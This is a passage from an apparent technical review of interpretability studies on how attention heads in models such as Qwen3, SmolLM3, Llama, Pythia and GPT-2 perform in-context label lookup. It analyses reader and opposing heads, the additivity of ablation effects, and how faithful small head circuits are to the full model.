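The effect on the answer is less clear. In a separate experiment, ablating the sixteen repeat-detecting heads lowered the signal only from +18 to +13 and the margin by 0.28 nats. Restoring the signal brought the margin back to within 0.04 nats of normal. But deleting the signal from the search vectors of twenty readers removed only a quarter to a third of its effect on prompts without repeats, and Gao and Gao could not trace the rest. In SmolLM3, ablating the repeat-detecting heads raised the margin by 0.90 nats, so they have shown the full chain from these heads to the answer only in Qwen.

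They also trained a small transformer from scratch to test why such a signal might form. The signal appeared only when the training data included prompts without repeats for which copying a label was never correct. When copying was always correct, the model learned the lookup without the signal.

### From the readers to the logits

The reader heads supply much of the information behind the answer but contribute little to it directly. On prompts with twelve examples, Qwen3-4B's average margin is 0.68 nats. Heads in layers 30–35 contribute 0.66 directly, heads in layers 21–29 contribute 0.14, and the late MLPs subtract 0.11.

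Gao and Gao tested how much of the effect of exchanging the classes passes through the readers. They patched twenty readers, replacing their outputs with those from a prompt with the classes exchanged. This produced about 60% of the full effect of the exchange in Qwen, all of it in SmolLM3 and about half in Llama. In SmolLM3 and Llama, patching sixteen random heads moved the margin by at most 0.16 nats.

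They then repeated the Qwen experiment while holding the inputs of later components at their normal values. Of the readers' effect, 25–35% went through late heads, 30–40% through late MLPs and about 35% directly to the logits. This partly conflicts with the direct contributions, in which the late MLPs worked against the class flip. The discrepancy may come from the prompts, which had six examples in one experiment and twelve in the other. In Llama, holding the later inputs at their normal values did not reduce the effect at all, so its readers seem to affect the logits directly.

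### Two query heads and ninety readers

Gao and Gao distinguish steps that a small named set of heads carries out from steps that depend on a population, a set of heads that have a measurable joint effect but are not individually necessary. The two query heads are their clearest example of a small set, since they carry 40% of the query flip. The readers are a population. The largest effect of ablating one reader is 0.09 nats, but ablating twenty together removes 0.74 nats, about as much as the whole margin on such prompts.

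The contrast is smaller for single ablations. Ablating one query head has an effect of 0.14 nats and ablating the other 0.12, not much more than ablating the largest reader. These effects add up to 0.26 nats, about half of the pair's patching effect of 0.53. We would expect this if ablation moves the pair halfway to the other class and patching moves it all the way, as on the scale Ahmad and colleagues proposed. Comparing the patching effect of the query heads with the ablation effect of the readers would therefore exaggerate the difference between them.

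The query step is also spread out in some models. In SmolLM3 it is spread over more heads, and no pair accounts for 40% of it. In Llama it extends over layers 10–27.

The figure of about ninety readers depends on how we count them. Gao and Gao define a reader as an upper-layer head that attends preferentially to labels of the query's class, and count 89 in Qwen3-4B. A separate count, made by ablating heads one at a time on other prompts, also found 89, but the two lists may not contain the same heads. About two dozen heads oppose the readers, so the margin is smaller than the readers' contribution to it.

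### The gain bound

Gao and Gao explain the size of the reader population by how little any one head writes. Suppose a head puts a share m of its attention on labels whose values differ by Δv between "foo" and "bar". Let W be the matrix that turns those values into the head's output. As before, w is the direction that separates the two labels and ρ the size of the final vector. The head's direct contribution to the margin then satisfies

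|contribution| ≤ m · ‖WΔv‖ · ‖w‖ / ρ

because the dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths. If no head contributes more than β, a margin of M needs at least M/β heads, rounded up.

In Qwen3-4B, no head directly wrote more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. The average margin on the twelve-example prompts was 0.68 nats, which would need at least four. Reversing the answer on those prompts changed the margin by 1.33 nats. Four heads could also produce that change, because a head that goes from +0.2 to −0.2 changes the margin by 0.4.

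The measured head counts are much higher than the bound requires. In Qwen, 14 heads carry half of the flip and 46 carry 80%; in SmolLM3, the counts are 8 and 45. The first 14 heads in Qwen change by about 0.05 nats each on average, and the next 32 by about 0.01, far less than the 0.4 that the bound allows. The bound rules out a single head that writes the whole answer, but most of the spread remains unexplained.

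Using the bound as an explanation has two further problems. First, 0.2 nats is only the largest contribution observed from any head, and the architecture would allow training to make W larger. Second, the bound covers only direct contributions. In Qwen, the readers act largely through later components, and a reader that writes 0.01 nats itself could still control a later head that writes 0.2. The argument therefore applies better to the late heads that write the answer than to the ninety readers.

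A direct test gave weak support. Gao and Gao expected that ablating the seven late heads with the largest direct contributions would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The margin fell by 0.16 nats, with an interval from a 0.56 fall to a 0.24 rise.

### Amplifying three readers

If the model needs many readers only because each one writes too little, a few readers with larger outputs should be able to replace the rest. Gao and Gao tried this with three strong readers, using rare words such as "zorp" and symbols such as "foo" as labels. The fourth row below is a calculation from their other results:

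| Change to Qwen3-4B | Rare words | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Three readers doubled | +0.40 | +0.25 |
| Three random heads doubled | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| The other seventeen readers ablated | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| Seventeen ablated, three multiplied by four: expected if effects add | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| Seventeen ablated, three multiplied by four: measured | −0.46 | −0.44 |

Multiplying the three readers' output by four recovered only 0.43 nats with rare words and 0.06 with symbols. Doubling the output adds one extra copy, worth 0.40 nats with rare words, so the three extra copies would have been worth 1.20 nats if their effects added up, more than the missing 0.89. Multiplying by eight made things worse.

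More output does help, but limited output can't be the whole reason for the spread. Gao and Gao conclude that the other seventeen readers carry information that these three lack. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier statement that a lack of signal in single heads "plays no part". They based that statement on a typical reader's attention scores, which are 0.2 to 0.4 nats higher for the matching class. But the scores also vary by about 0.5 nats from one label position to another, so a single reader will often give a wrong label the highest score. Adding up many readers could average out such errors, while amplifying three would amplify their errors too.

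The test does not rule out other explanations. The readers sit in several layers, so ablating the early ones may change what the later ones attend to. A large artificial output also changes the scale of the residual stream for everything after it, which is probably why multiplying by eight breaks the model even when all the readers are intact.

Other components may also make up for the loss of a single reader, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found partial compensation of this kind for many heads in Pythia-1B, so a reader could normally contribute more than the 0.09 nats measured when it is removed.

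### Why training might spread the work

Gao and Gao leave open why training spread the lookup over so many heads. The training objective may not determine how many heads share the lookup. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) analyses a toy attention model with three heads in which the loss depends only on the sum of the heads' contributions to each feature, so the loss is the same whether one head contributes everything or all three share it. Yet gradient descent from small random weights puts each feature in a single head. Some additional cause is needed to explain Qwen's ninety readers.

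The small transformer that Gao and Gao trained from scratch also concentrated the lookup. It had 32 heads and was trained only on this kind of task, and one or two reader heads in its last layer supported margins of about 10 nats. Gao and Gao attribute this to its heads having enough output, but that leaves open why the heads in Qwen don't.

Further training can concentrate a spread-out task in fewer heads. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave each attention connection a learned on-off switch and trained GPT-2 to use as few connections as possible while keeping its prediction loss near the original. The trained model used 0.22% of its connections, and its loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. On a task that involved copying a string of letters, explaining 90% of the model's preference for the right answer took 61 heads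 in the original model and nine in the retrained one. Across several tasks in GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter model, the number of heads needed fell by a factor of 1.4 to 4.5.

So GPT-2 can do the task at that level of performance without the original spread over 61 heads. The extra training changed the weights, so the experiment doesn't show that nine of those heads were mainly responsible for the behaviour beforehand. Copying letters is also simpler than matching sentences by class, and nobody has tried the same training on Qwen's reader heads.

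Another possible cause is that heads have several functions. Under the superposition hypothesis, which *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* reviews, each neuron in a network takes part in several overlapping features. If the same is true of heads, a reader head may not be able to specialise in writing "foo" without impairing its other functions.

Results with ordinary words as labels are at least compatible with this. When Gao and Gao used labels such as "animal" and "food", they found 73 additional heads in layers 16–27 of Qwen that each lowered the margin by more than 0.03 nats when removed. These heads attend to the labels in the same way when the labels are "foo" and "bar", but then they barely affect the answer. Which heads matter therefore depends on the word the model has to copy, even when the lookup is the same.

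### Readers in smaller and larger models

Gao and Gao repeated their head-by-head census in four sizes of Qwen3. They removed each head in roughly the upper half of the network and counted it as a reader if the margin fell and the 95% interval excluded zero. The prompts used natural classes, such as English and Spanish, with several kinds of label:

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
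| Heads tested | 288 | 288 | 640 | 640 |
| Readers | 70 | 48 | 89 | 103 |
| Readers as a share of heads tested | 24% | 17% | 14% | 16% |
| Sum of single-reader effects, in nats | −2.08 | −2.60 | −4.69 | −5.94 |
| Largest reader's share of the margin | 22% | 18% | 18% | 15% |

They conclude that larger models spread the lookup over more heads. The falling share of the largest reader supports this, but the number of readers does not rise steadily with model size. It falls between 0.6B and 1.7B, and the jump at 4B comes with more than twice as many heads to test. The fairest comparison is between 4B and 8B, where the same number of heads was tested: the count rises by 14 and the largest share falls by three percentage points. At this threshold, about 2.5% of inactive heads would also pass as readers by chance, or seven of 288 and sixteen of 640.

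The five strongest reader heads are at the same layer and head positions in the 4B and 8B models. Gao and Gao fitted each model separately and can't say whether the match comes from the starting weights, the order of the training data or the task.

Size alone doesn't determine whether readers form. Qwen3-0.6B has them, but the larger OLMo 2 1B, whose training checkpoints are public, never develops them. OLMo 2 7B could already copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint tested, and matching by class appeared by 630 billion training tokens. Readers can also become more important late in training. After Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned on labelling prompts for 400 steps, ablating its readers hurt performance roughly three times as much as before.

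The lookup works only for classes that the model already represents. For instance, Qwen fails to label words by whether they have an odd or even number of letters, however many examples it gets. When Gao and Gao wrote a class direction into the matching labels and the query of such prompts, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Because they supplied the class themselves, the experiment tests only the later steps of the lookup, which could evidently use the class.

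Their account covers short inputs with two classes, single-token labels and at most twelve examples. It does not extend to following instructions, writing long texts or distinguishing many classes, and the largest model they tested has 8 billion parameters. Even within these limits, the readers are not always detectable. Ablating twenty of them in Llama worsens performance by 0.56 nats with twelve examples, but with six examples the effect is −0.06 nats and the interval includes zero.

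## Heads that push against the answer, and when effects add up

Ablating twenty reader heads in Qwen3-4B lowers the margin by 0.74 nats, but ablating twenty-four other heads raises it by 1.39. Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effect puts both kinds near the top without distinguishing them, and keeping only the heads whose removal lowers the margin misses the second kind.

Wang's study of function-vector heads shows that ranking heads by effect size can be misleading. Wang sorted heads in three small models into supporting and opposing ones, then listed the 20 heads in each model with the largest effects of either sign. On one family of tasks, these lists included 9 of the 14 opposing heads but only 1 of the 27 supporting heads. On another, they included 16 of the 27 supporting heads but only 1 of the 13 opposing heads.

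### Copy suppression

Some opposing heads are useful outside the task in which they oppose the answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one such head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this suppression, it kept 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions for web text.

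On ordinary text, this head improves the model's predictions overall. But when the correct answer is a name that already appears in the prompt, the head makes the model less likely to give that answer. McDougall and colleagues suggest that such heads might form to curb overconfidence or naive copying, but did not test either explanation.

### Supporting and opposing heads on number rules

Wang's prompts contain four pairs of numbers from 0 to 7, each labelled A or B by a hidden rule, and a fifth pair for the model to label. In the "hierarchical" family, the rule is that the first number is above 3, the second is above 3, the sum is above 7, or the two are equal. In the "modular" family, the sum must be divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Wang tested both families on Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, which makes six settings, and selected heads separately in each:

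1. Measure each head's direct contribution to the margin on 192 prompts, and subtract its average contribution when the labels are shuffled. Keep the heads for which the difference is statistically significant, and add the 20 to 27 heads with the largest raw contributions of either sign.
2. Take 200 pairs of prompts that have the same query but different rules. Patch each candidate's direct contribution from one prompt into the other, and measure what share of the difference in margin this restores. A head is supporting if it reliably restores at least 5%, and opposing if it moves the margin at least 5% the wrong way.
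3. Fix the two lists, then ablate each group separately and both together on 500 new prompts.

This gave 54 supporting and 27 opposing assignments. (These are not all different heads, because one head can have a role in both families.) Zero ablation had these effects, with changes in margin in nats:

| Setting | Supporting removed | Opposing removed | Both removed | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, opposing removed |
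|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

The roles predicted the direction of the group's effect in every setting. Removing the opposing heads raised accuracy in every setting, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, or 12 to 34 more correct answers out of 500. In the first row, the effects of the two groups cancel almost exactly.

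Most of the opposition depends on what the prompt contains. The opposing heads attend less to the labels than the supporting heads do, and more to the commas and spaces, but the examples and the query still supply most of the direct contribution in 20 of the 27 cases. Wang took the strongest opposing head in each setting, kept its attention weights fixed and shuffled which token's information each weight applied to. This removed 52% to 83% of the head's negative contribution, so these heads aren't simply adding a constant preference for one label.

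### What the accuracy gains mean

The intact models get only 55% to 61% right on a two-way choice. One reason may be that four examples don't always determine the rule. Wang illustrates the task with the examples 3,5 → A; 1,2 → B; 4,5 → A; 2,3 → B and the query 6,3. The intended rule is that the sum is above 7, which gives A. But the rule "the second number is above 3" also fits all four examples, and it gives B. A head that favours B here is counted as opposing the answer, even though B is also consistent with the examples.

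The labels may also be unbalanced. If Wang drew the rules and numbers uniformly, a model that always gave the label for "rule not met" would score about 61% on the hierarchical family and 71% on the modular one. The intact model scores no higher than this in any setting. An ablation could therefore raise accuracy by pushing the model towards the more common label, without making it better at inferring the rule.

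Accuracy and margin can move in opposite directions. When Wang removed both groups from the 410M model on modular rules, the average margin fell by 0.14 nats but accuracy rose from 55.6% to 64.0%. This is possible because accuracy depends only on whether each margin is above zero. If two margins change from +3.0 and −0.1 to +2.0 and +0.1, the average falls by 0.4 nats while accuracy rises from 50% to 100%.

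Margin and accuracy conflicted more sharply under mean ablation. Replacing the supporting heads' outputs with their averages lowered the average margin in all three modular settings, by 0.31 to 0.40 nats, but raised accuracy in all three, by 4.0 to 8.8 points.

It is also unclear how many of these heads are function-vector heads in the usual sense. Todd and colleagues' ranking puts heads that lower the probability of the correct answer at the bottom, while Wang deliberately selects heads with either positive or negative effects and does not establish how much the two selections overlap. The models are also small, and Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy depends more on function-vector heads in larger models.

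### Heads that change roles

Wang's groups of heads kept their roles when tested on the other rule family. In the 410M model, however, the six heads that opposed the answer on hierarchical rules supported it on antonyms, where removing them lowered the correct word's logit by 1.56. They still opposed the answer on capital cities. Removing one of the six alone lowered the correct antonym's logit by 0.07 and had almost no effect on capitals.

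The antonym result is weaker evidence than the number-rule results because Wang measured only the correct word's logit, not its lead over an alternative. Removing six heads could lower the logits of many words together and leave their ranking largely unchanged.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, found that attention heads had unstable roles in four Llama 3 models on mathematics, syntax and common-sense questions. They gave every head an adjustable gate and trained the gates to make the correct text more likely. In one version they added a slight pressure to keep gates open, so a head whose gate still closed was probably interfering. Across ten runs with different random seeds, 59% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model interfered on syntax questions at least once, but almost none did in all ten.

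Nam and colleagues conclude that a head can help alongside some heads and interfere alongside others. The 59% figure probably overestimates the share of heads that change roles, because a head needs to interfere only once in ten runs to be counted, and noise in the fitting would also produce some of these cases.

The name-completion task in GPT-2 small provides more direct evidence. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ablated the 118 heads outside the known 26-head circuit. This lowered the margin by 1.44 nats when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 nats when the circuit had already been ablated. The effect of ablating the copy-suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues studied also changes sign. Ablating this head normally raises the margin by 1.25 nats, but lowers it by 0.27 nats once the main name-copying heads are gone.

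### Opposing heads in Qwen and Llama

Gao and Gao's twenty-four opposing heads, which they call "brakes", are in layers 22–34 of Qwen3-4B. Removing them nearly triples the margin. Removing twenty-four random heads also raises it, but only by 0.22 nats.

Gao and Gao argue that these heads correct a bias towards recent examples. The readers' attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label to the last, which multiplies attention by about 1.6 to 2.3. The opposing heads counteract this by writing against the most recent label. Without them, the model tends to favour whichever label came last.

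Recency can't explain all 1.39 nats, though. If the last label is correct on half of the prompts, a head that only opposed the last label would lower the margin on those prompts and raise it equally on the others, so removing it would leave the average margin unchanged. These heads must also oppose the correct label more generally, perhaps through copy suppression.

How training produces them is also unclear. Gao and Gao expected fine-tuning on prompts with many examples, where a recency bias is harmful, to strengthen the opposing heads. But removing the heads raised the margin by 1.32 nats after this fine-tuning, compared with 1.44 nats after fine-tuning on prompts with few examples.

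Other experiments used labels with meanings of their own. In one version of a prompt, "animal" labels sentences about animals and "food" labels sentences about food; in the other, the labels are exchanged. If N is the margin with natural labels and F the margin with exchanged ones, then

R = (N + F)/2 and P = (N − F)/2

where R is the part of the margin that follows the examples and P the part that follows the words' meanings. A head that holds down P alone opposes the correct answer when the labels are natural and supports it when they are exchanged.

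Gao and Gao removed heads one at a time in four sizes of Qwen3 and added up the effects of those whose removal raised P:

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, in nats | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| P, in nats | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Margin with exchanged labels | −0.03 | +0.14 | +0.35 | +1.05 |
| Heads that hold down P | 23 | 24 | 54 | 74 |
| Sum of their effects on P, in nats | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

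They connect the growing hold on word meaning to larger models' greater tendency to follow exchanged labels. Both rise at every size, but not in proportion. Between 1.7B and 4B, the hold grows by about 1.5 nats and the exchanged-label margin by only 0.21. Between 4B and 8B, the hold grows by 0.4 and the margin by 0.70. The readers' combined effect also rises at every size, so we can't tell from four models which change matters more. The opposing heads' effect on the ordinary margin peaks at 3.8 nats in the 4B model and falls to 3.3 in the 8B model.

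Testing heads one at a time barely detects the opposing heads in Llama-3.2-3B. Of the 288 heads that Gao and Gao tested in the upper layers, none changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 changed it by no more than 0.03. They then removed the twenty-four top-ranked opposing heads together on new prompts, and the margin rose by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads.

Even if all 17 heads outside the ±0.03 range were opposing heads at the 0.12 limit, the individual effects of the twenty-four heads would add up to at most 2.25 nats. The true sum is probably well below that, and perhaps below 1.90. But the 95% interval for the joint effect runs from 1.12 to 2.67 nats, so the experiment is inconclusive on whether the effects add up.

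### When single-head effects add up

D(i) is again the drop in margin from ablating head i, and D(S) the drop from ablating a set S. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general formula for patching several components at once, which in this notation is

D(S) = Σ D(i) + Σ I(T)

The first sum runs over the heads in S, and the second over every subset T with at least two heads. I(T) is the interaction within that subset, which for two heads is D({1, 2}) − D(1) − D(2). Adding up single-head effects gives the combined effect when the interactions are zero or cancel.

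Interactions between heads can be very large. In GPT-2 small, ablating the name-completion circuit does 4.75 nats of damage, and ablating the other 118 heads does 1.44. If these effects added up, ablating all 144 heads would do 6.19 nats of damage. It actually does 3.68, which is less than ablating the circuit alone.

The effects of Wang's two groups are much closer to additive. Under zero ablation, the joint effect is within 0.09 nats of the sum of the two group effects in every setting. Under mean ablation, the gap reaches 0.17 nats. The near-perfect cancellation in the 410M model also disappears under mean ablation, where removing both groups lowers the margin by 0.17 nats.

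The evidence on whether the opposing heads react to the supporting ones also depends on the type of ablation. If they did react, removing them should matter less once the supporting heads are gone. Under zero ablation, there is no consistent sign of this. Under mean ablation, the effect of removing the opposing heads shrinks by 36% to 61% in five of the six settings, as copy suppression would predict. Because Wang compared whole groups, even a perfect match wouldn't show that the effects of the individual heads within each group add up.

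Gao and Gao found a clear case in which the effects of individual heads did not add up. On prompts with rare-word labels, removing a group of heads in layers 22 and 23 of Qwen together lowered the margin by 0.36 nats, but the signed effects of removing each head alone summed to a drop of only 0.01. With symbols as labels, the joint drop was 0.19 nats and the summed drop was 0.08. Removing some of these heads raised the margin when the rest of the group was intact, but not once the others were gone.

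One head suppressing another would produce this pattern. In the earlier example, one head writes +2.0 nats and a second cancels 40% of it. Removing the first lowers the margin by 1.2 nats, and removing the second raises it by 0.8. These two effects add up to a drop of 0.4, but removing both heads lowers the margin by 1.2. Backup heads also break additivity, since they do little until the heads they replace are removed.

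Direct contributions to the margin always add up because they are terms in one sum. Adding ablation effects is safe when the later layers respond linearly over the range of the changes, or when the heads' effects are otherwise independent. It is also safer when the changes are small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interaction between a head and the rest of the model is at most the product of the size of the change in the head's output, the size of the change in everything that bypasses the head, and the largest curvature of the later layers' response. Halving both changes cuts this limit to a quarter if the curvature stays the same.

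Noising and denoising give the same effect for a head when this interaction is zero, so we can check for it by comparing them. On a subject–verb agreement task in GPT-2 small, where the paired prompts differ by a single word, the two methods ranked heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On name completion with unrelated names in the second prompt, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

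Researchers can also test a proposed set directly by ablating all its heads together on new prompts and comparing the result with the sum of their individual effects. To check whether one head interacts with the rest of the set, they can measure its effect before and after removing the others, as Gong and colleagues do to find backups. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in the head's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed heads, so researchers don't have to test every subset. If the set passes such a test, researchers can safely add effects for that set, ablation method and kind of prompt, but not necessarily for others.

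## Whether a small set of components can stand in for the whole model

Ablating a set of heads together shows how much the model depends on them, but not whether they are enough on their own, because the remaining heads may also contribute substantially. A keep-only test instead keeps the set and replaces everything else. Gao and Gao ran several such tests on Qwen3-4B. The outcome depended heavily on the values they used for the replaced heads, and it also depends on whether a margin that is too large counts as a success.

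### Keeping 79 heads, then 189

Gao and Gao started with the 67 heads they had named while tracing the lookup. They added 12 more by screening heads one at a time, which brought the set to 79 of the model's 1,152 heads (6.9%). They later screened heads on prompts with ordinary words as labels and added another 110, for a total of 189 (16.4%).

The test replaced the other heads only at the final arrow. The late MLPs stayed in place, and every other position in the prompt ran normally, so each label token already held the class of its example. The results therefore apply to how the model reads the labels and produces an answer, but not to how it writes the classes into the labels.

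The table gives the average margin in nats when outputs from another prompt with the same two labels replace those of the missing heads:

| Heads kept | Symbols as labels | Rare words as labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| The 79 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| The 189 | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random set about as large as the 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao describe the 79 heads as keeping about 60% of the margin. In this table, they keep 59% with rare words and 49% with symbols. With mean outputs as the replacement, they keep 77% and 60%. The estimate for symbols is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 9% to 84% of the intact margin. Still, the 79 heads clearly do better than random heads.

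Much of the margin that the named heads don't account for comes from the early layers. Removing all the unnamed heads in layers 0–19 lowers the margin by 0.16 nats with symbols and 0.29 with rare words, at least a quarter of the total. But when Gao and Gao removed the 640 heads in these layers one at a time, the margin changed by no more than 0.02 nats for 636 of them. The loss is the sum of about six hundred effects of a few thousandths of a nat each, so no list of individually important heads could recover it.

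### A margin that is too large

With 189 heads, the margin is 2.6 times the intact value for symbols and 2.1 times for rare words. Whether such a set is faithful depends on how faithfulness is defined. Wang and colleagues, in a study of GPT-2 small, required the difference between the circuit's margin and the model's to be small. The margin with 189 heads differs from the model's by 0.89 nats for symbols and 1.26 for rare words, while the margin with no heads differs by only 0.69 and 0.95. By that standard, the 189-head set imitates the model less well than an empty set does, and the 79-head set is the best of the three.

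Many studies, including *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a different score:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

As before, F(C) and F(M) are the average margins of the circuit and the whole model, and F(∅) is the margin when nothing is kept. An empty circuit scores 0 and the whole model scores 1, but the score has no upper limit. The 79 heads score 0.59 with symbols and 0.51 with rare words, while the 189 heads score 2.3 in both cases. Circuit searches generally stop at the smallest circuit that reaches a target such as 0.8, so a set that scores 2.3 would pass easily.

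Gao and Gao call the 189-head circuit complete within the layers where the lookup happens, because removing the remaining heads there no longer lowers the margin. This is good evidence that the circuit contains what the model needs at the final arrow to prefer the right label, but weak evidence that the circuit can be used to predict how strong that preference is.

The excess comes from opposing heads outside the set, and the selection method made it likely. At least 73 of the 110 later heads were chosen because removing each one lowered the margin. Keeping helpful heads and leaving out harmful ones will usually produce an overshoot. In the toy model with thirty supporting heads and eighteen opposing ones, keeping only the supporting heads gives 3.0 nats instead of 1.2. In Qwen, removing only the heads outside the set in layers 20–27 raised the margin by 0.40 nats with symbols and 0.99 with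 rare words.

A set of 79 heads gives a smaller margin than the intact model and a set of 189 gives a larger one, so some set in between would probably match the intact margin almost exactly. That match would mostly reflect where the experimenter stopped adding heads, because the omitted heads that raise the margin would happen to cancel those that lower it.

The other two models gave similar results. In SmolLM3, a set of 122 of the 576 heads (21%) gave a margin larger than the intact model's by 0.87 nats with symbols and 1.01 with rare words. In Llama, a set of 163 of the 672 heads (24%) exceeded the intact margin by 0.03 nats with symbols and 0.75 with rare words. Only Llama with symbols came close to the intact margin on these prompts.

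The list does carry over to a closely related model. In the version of Qwen3-4B trained to follow instructions, Gao and Gao kept only the 189 heads they had found in the base model. With symbols, the margin was 0.43 nats higher than in the intact model, and with rare words it was 1.29 nats higher, though both intervals include zero. Removing those 189 heads instead lowered the margin by 0.61 nats with symbols and 1.00 with rare words, about as much as removing every head (0.60 and 1.00), so the other 963 heads could not support the answer by themselves.

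### What replaces the missing heads

Gao and Gao first replaced the output of each head outside the kept set with its average over natural text. The resulting margins did not distinguish good sets of heads from bad ones. The margin fell to −0.79 nats for rare words and −0.88 for symbols with the named heads, compared with −0.83 and −0.79 with random heads, and −0.82 and −0.81 with no heads. The natural-text averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' usual outputs than averages over the task's own prompts. Replacing about a thousand heads' outputs with them probably pushed the residual stream outside the range that the late layers can handle.

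A replacement can also be too similar to the original. In an early version of the test, Gao and Gao took the replacement outputs from the next prompt in their dataset. The dataset stored each prompt twice in a row, with a different pair of label words each time, so the next prompt often had the same sentences in the same order. The replaced heads could therefore still supply information about which examples matched the query. With this replacement, the 79 heads seemed to exceed the intact margin by 0.49 nats on prompts with symbols, reaching 189% of it. After Gao and Gao corrected the error, the same heads fell 0.28 nats short, reaching only 49%.

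On prompts with ordinary words as labels, the same mistake had the opposite effect, because the next prompt had its labels swapped and the replacement outputs therefore favoured the wrong answer. One result for SmolLM3 reversed once Gao and Gao fixed this. The bias was harder to notice because it could make a circuit look either better or worse.

Two reasonable ways of replacing heads' outputs can still give different results. For prompts with word labels, using outputs from another prompt gave margins 0.5 to 0.9 nats lower than using averages. Gao and Gao point out that the other prompt has the opposite answer half of the time, so its outputs lower the margin in those cases if the replaced heads carry evidence about the answer. But the outputs raise the margin the other half of the time, so the gap also suggests that the later layers respond nonlinearly.

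### Why word labels need 110 more heads

When the labels are meaningful words, part of the margin follows the examples (R) and part follows what the words mean (P). The heads that Gao and Gao had identified on prompts with arbitrary labels kept only 24% of R in Qwen, 44% in SmolLM3 and 47% in Llama. In Qwen, the later screen found 73 extra heads in layers 16–27 and 37 in layers 28–35, where Gao and Gao had expected at most ten.

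They attribute this to the kind of token the model has to copy. Many heads can weakly raise the logit of a word like "animal", but only a few readers copy arbitrary tokens. On word-label prompts, the individual effects of the newly found heads added up to a drop of about 10 nats, compared with 3 nats for the heads already named.

Keeping 189 heads and replacing the outputs of the rest with outputs from other prompts left R within 0.16 nats of its intact value of 2.87, with an interval from 0.71 below that value to 0.38 above it. Using averages as replacements instead raised R to 0.97 nats above its intact value and raised P by 2.8 nats, more than doubling it. P also depends heavily on MLPs. Removing the MLPs outside the late layers lowered P by 3.8 nats with word labels and 1.1 with symbols, so a list of heads leaves out much of what determines the margin when the labels are meaningful.

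The circuit also isn't minimal in the simple sense of needing every head, since removing any one head has little effect. Gao and Gao did not test Wang and colleagues' weaker criterion for minimality, so it is unclear how many of the 189 heads are superfluous.

### Behaviours that depend on fewer heads

Some behaviours depend on far fewer heads. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies how Pythia-1B, which has 128 heads, chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The key to the cabinet". The circuit it describes has one attention head and 18 neurons, the individual units of an MLP. Ten neurons process whether the subject is singular or plural, the head carries that information to the end of the phrase, and the other eight neurons help use it to produce the verb.

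The model normally prefers the correct verb by 3.48 nats. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages reduced this preference to 0.76 nats, so the circuit accounted for 78% of it. Replacing them instead with activations from the same sentence with a plural subject moved the preference to −2.29 nats, 83% of the way to the −3.48 that the model gives when it reads the plural sentence.

The second test differs from a keep-only test because it leaves the rest of the model running. It shows that the circuit carries most of the information about the subject's number, but not that the circuit could determine the verb on its own. Yao and colleagues say the circuit is not the complete mechanism, because another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number.

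Even on comparable tests, agreement is much more concentrated than the lookup in Qwen. Swapping the output of the one head moved the verb preference 68% of the way, whereas Gao and Gao had to patch twenty readers to get about 60% of the effect of exchanging the classes. The agreement circuit also works on other kinds of sentence. On examples from Wikipedia, averaging its activations removed 73% of the preference, and swapping them moved it 82% of the way.

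However, the heads responsible for a behaviour can change during training even when the behaviour is stable. Pythia-1B had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when two heads in layer 15 were mostly responsible for it. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. Accuracy was between 95% and 99% at both steps.

A few heads can also be critical when the model has to learn a label from examples. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 26B, a Google model that accepts images, two pictures that shared a made-up label such as "XXX". Both had the same pattern, such as a small shape, a large one and another small one. The model then had to say which of two new pictures was also an "XXX". One had the same pattern with different objects, and the other had familiar objects in a different pattern.

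| Heads set to zero | Chose the same pattern, answering directly | Chose the same pattern, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| The strongest | 86.7% | 100% |
| The three strongest | 50% | 100% |

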